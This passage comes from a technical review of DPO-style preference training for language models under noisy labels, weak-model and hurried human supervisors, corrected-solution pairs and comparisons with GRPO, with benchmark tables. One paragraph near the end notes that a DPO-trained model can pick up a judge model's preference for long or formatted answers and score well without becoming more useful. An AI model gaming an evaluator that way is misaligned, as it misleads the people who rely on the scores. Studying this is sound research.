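| MMLU-Pro | 29.5 | 33.5 / 29.3 / 11.3 | 37.4 / 34.3 / 31.7 |
| MixEval-Hard | 25.5 | 25.4 / 22.4 / 13.0 | 32.9 / 29.1 / 27.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 1.7 | 5.3 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 6.9 / 5.8 / 1.7 |

With half of the labels swapped at random, DPO on unlimited data would leave the SFT model unchanged. Scores on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro were close to this prediction, within a point of the SFT model's. On the other two tests, scores fell by 3.1 points (MixEval-Hard) and 1.7 points (Arena-Hard).

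Labels that are all wrong are as consistent as correct labels, but they favour the worse response in each pair. The GSM8K score of zero is therefore a sign that training succeeded in moving the model towards worse responses. The training pairs came from chat data with few school mathematics prompts, so the damage spread beyond the kinds of prompt common in those pairs.

The Arena-Hard scores started so low that even a small loss could reduce them to zero, so the last row does not show that chat is more sensitive to noise than mathematics. The experiment also did not test noise levels between 0% and 50%, where most estimates of real label noise lie.

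TPO's advantage comes partly from the design of the test. TPO's loss includes a clean gold response for every prompt, no matter how many of the other labels are wrong. DPO used those gold responses only during the earlier SFT stage, and only the reference model in its loss kept the trained model close to them. The result supports training on trusted answers alongside noisy pairs, which requires at least one reliable source of data.

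### Weak models and hurried people as supervisors

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) studied that harder case in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*. In their experiments, small language models supervised larger ones, first by writing example solutions for SFT and then by choosing between pairs of responses for DPO. The larger models wrote these pairs, with new ones in each round of training.

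The researchers used three tasks. GSM8K has a known answer for each problem. BIRD requires database queries, which they ran to check the results. SaferPaca mixes general instructions with unsafe requests, and they used GPT-4o to compare the responses with reference answers. A separate study used people in place of the small models.

| Task | Source of the preference labels | Model trained | Effect of DPO after SFT |
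|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | Little or no gain |
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B | Little or no gain |
| BIRD | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 70B | Little or no gain |
| SaferPaca | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | Little or no gain |
| GSM8K | Known answers | Mistral 7B | Clear gain |
| Alpaca instructions | People with under a minute per pair | Llama 3 70B | Gain, then a plateau |

In the first four rows, DPO fails on mathematics, code and general instructions. Off-policy data can't be the reason, because the models in training generated the responses. The fifth row suggests that the labels are the cause. When Ye and colleagues replaced the small model's choices on GSM8K with choices based on the known answers, DPO improved the model even though the SFT examples still contained errors.

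The small models probably made systematic mistakes. Ye and colleagues had trained them to pick a reference solution over a poor solution from an unfinished version of the same small model, but then used them to compare two solutions by a larger model, which may both look convincing. If a small model consistently prefers the same kind of faulty reasoning, more comparisons from it will only teach that preference more thoroughly.

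The strength of the KL penalty, β, had a large effect. A low β gave the best results on GSM8K when labels were based on known answers, but it made the model worse when the labels came from the small model. With those labels, only a narrow range of higher values helped. To reach a margin of 2, the log-ratio of the two responses has to change by about 67 when β = 0.03, but by 0.67 when β = 3. A high β therefore limits how much the model learns from the supervisor's errors, but also how far it can move away from errors it learned during SFT.

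Gao, Alon and Metzler, by contrast, found that raising β didn't reduce the harm from wrong labels in T5 models. They used random errors, a single round of pairs and much smaller models, and any of these could explain the difference. Their finding shouldn't discourage developers from trying a higher β when a weak model supplies the labels.

As an alternative, Ye and colleagues proposed iterative label refinement, which uses comparisons to repair the SFT data. It trains two models on separate halves of the examples, and each writes new answers for the half it hasn't seen. The supervisor compares each new answer with the old one, and the method replaces up to 15% of the examples per round. The method then trains a new model on the revised set.

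Refinement worked better than DPO in all four tests with small-model supervisors, but the two methods used different comparisons. Refinement compares an old example with a new answer, while DPO compares two answers from one model, which may be harder to tell apart. Replacing examples without asking the supervisors made the results worse, so their choices must have contained some useful information.

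People were better supervisors than the small models. Workers had one to two minutes to write each example and 30 to 60 seconds to compare two responses. DPO improved quickly and then levelled off with a low β, and improved slowly with a high β. Refinement still did better, but the claim that DPO fails under unreliable supervision doesn't hold for this part of the study. Ye and colleagues suggest that comparing responses to these instructions is fairly easy even in a hurry.

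Two details make the human results less certain. The researchers collected DPO comparisons only for β = 0.1 and reused them for the other values, so in the second round the models with those values trained on responses from a different model. GPT-4o judged the final answers, and the workers' examples were usually shorter than GPT-4's answers to the same instructions, so a model could have scored better partly by writing more.

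### Corrected solutions that share most of their text

In the studies so far, the labels or the prompts varied. Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*, come closer to isolating the effect of similar responses. They collected wrong solutions by Qwen3-8B to mathematics problems and had Gemini 2.5 Pro correct only the faulty steps. They kept a correction if its final answer was right and no more than 60% of its tokens fell outside the longest sequence it shared with the original. This gave about 4,000 pairs, with the correction as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one.

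The labels are about as clean as checking answers can make them. They aren't perfect, because Gemini could see the correct answer in some cases, and a correction that reached it through a faulty step would still pass.

The next table shows the results of training on these data. The first column averages six mathematics tests. Connect4 measures how well a model plays the board game, which wasn't in the training data. The last column also includes a set of graduate-level science questions.

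| Training | Mathematics | Connect4 | IFEval | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 10.9 | 83.0 | 47.1 |
| SFT on the corrected solutions | 50.5 | 14.1 | 80.0 | 49.4 |
| DPO | 46.9 | 31.8 | 84.7 | 49.6 |
| Binary cross-entropy (BCE) | 51.5 | 31.1 | 85.8 | 52.8 |
| BCE with a shifting threshold (BCO) | 52.1 | 36.0 | 84.8 | 53.3 |

SFT on the corrections raised the mathematics average by 3.7 points, so the data contained useful information, but DPO on the same corrections left the average almost unchanged. DPO did preserve instruction following, which SFT damaged. DPO's 2.5-point gain on the overall average is misleading because 2.3 points came from Connect4, where scores ranged from 3.1 to 36.0 depending on how the same model was trained.

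Lin and Han attribute the poor mathematics result to DPO's focus on the difference between two responses. Late in training, the implicit reward of the rejected solutions fell sharply while that of the chosen ones stopped growing. That is enough to lower the loss, but it doesn't make a correct solution more likely. Their BCE loss treats each response separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}=-\log\sigma(r_c)-\log\sigma(-r_r)$$

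Suppose both solutions have become less probable, with implicit rewards of −1 for the chosen one and −3 for the rejected one. The margin of 2 is large enough that DPO gives both gradients a weight of only 0.12. BCE gives the chosen solution's gradient a weight of 0.73 and the rejected one's a weight of 0.05, so it mainly makes the correct solution more likely again. BCO does the same after subtracting a running average of the implicit rewards, so that the loss still has an effect once most rewards are high.

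The example also shows why BCE doesn't act only on the corrected steps, as Lin and Han suggest. The gradients for the words before the first difference always cancel under DPO, but under BCE they cancel only while the two weights are equal, as they are at the start. With weights of 0.73 and 0.05, BCE strongly pushes up the probability of the shared opening. This may be part of why the method works, because a model must write the opening before it can reach the corrected step.

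This is good evidence that clean labels don't guarantee a gain from DPO, but weaker evidence that similarity prevented one, because the comparison of losses used only one set of pairs. DPO raised the score by 2.4 points on a 500-problem subset of MATH, lowered it by 4.0 on AMC (a competition for school students), and didn't change it on either year of AIME. DPO might have done better with other settings or with an added SFT term.

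Lin and Han also varied the pairs while keeping the BCO loss. The model averaged 49.0 on mathematics when trained with 2,000 corrected solutions, but 44.1, below the untrained model, with 2,000 solutions that Gemini had written from scratch. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found the same pattern on general prompts, and their best result with revisions also came from a loss that directly raises the probability of the chosen response. Both studies therefore give some support to the advice to pair edited responses with such a loss. Neither study shows whether the edits help because the pairs differ less or because the chosen response stays close to what the model already writes.

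### DPO and reinforcement learning by task

Lin and Han also trained Qwen3-8B with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and GRPO reinforces those that score better than the rest of the group. The table compares GRPO with DPO.

| Test | Before training | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 36.3 |
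| AIME 2025 | 19.3 | 19.3 | 28.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 77.5 |
| Connect4 | 10.9 | 31.8 | 7.7 |
| IFEval | 83.0 | 84.7 | 81.2 |

GRPO did far better on the kind of problem it was trained on but slightly harmed performance on other kinds. Longer reinforcement learning had a similar effect on Olmo 3.1 Think, raising its AIME score but lowering its AlpacaEval score.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the loss, because DPO trained on 4,000 fixed pairs while GRPO kept generating and checking new solutions. GRPO's advantage on mathematics still fits Swamy and colleagues' explanation for the benefit of online training on summaries, which is that judging a response is simpler than writing one. The difference is extreme in mathematics, where checking an answer takes one comparison with a stored number but reaching it can take pages of work.

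The two approaches can also complement each other. Starting GRPO from the BCO-trained model scored 41.3 on AIME 2024 and 36.7 on AIME 2025, better than GRPO alone. DPO before reinforcement learning also helped in the Olmo 3 experiments. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce correct solutions that the model sometimes finds, and training on corrected solutions can help the model find them more often. That explanation fits Lin and Han's pairs better than Olmo's, which came from two other models and had no corrected steps.

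### Comparing results across the two settings

Chat and mathematics scores have different biases. A language model that judges chat may favour long or heavily formatted answers. If a similar model labelled the training pairs, a model trained with DPO can learn the same bias and score well without becoming more useful. An answer checker for mathematics doesn't reward style, but it may mark a correct answer wrong because the format is unexpected. A rise on Arena-Hard and a fall on GSM8K could therefore both come from a change in presentation. Developers could check this by reading a sample of the newly failed answers.

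The experiments that controlled the labels most clearly also used fairly small models. Apart from Olmo 3's larger version and the Llama 3 70B runs, the models here had 8 billion parameters or fewer. A larger model didn't fix DPO's problems when Ye and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model to supervise one ten times larger, but that result concerns the gap between supervisor and model, and the larger model might have done well with better labels. Using on-policy responses didn't fix the problems either, so fresh pairs from the model can't replace a reliable way to rank them.

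Evidence about human taste doesn't transfer to mathematics. The high rates of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 are little guide to how often an answer checker is wrong, and a flip rate estimated from human labels shouldn't be used to correct a checker's labels, or vice versa. The effects of text shared by the chosen and rejected responses should transfer more easily, because the gradients cancel the same way in any subject, although displacement is more likely to do harm in mathematics.

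It is still unclear whether a moderate share of wrong labels, such as 20%, does more harm in mathematics or in chat. Saeidi and colleagues tested only 50% and 100%, and Ye and colleagues let the supervisor's errors vary with the task. A direct test would collect equal numbers of one model's own responses to mathematics and chat prompts, flip the same share of labels in each set, and train the model on them. It would then measure how much worse the model performs than a version trained on the original labels.
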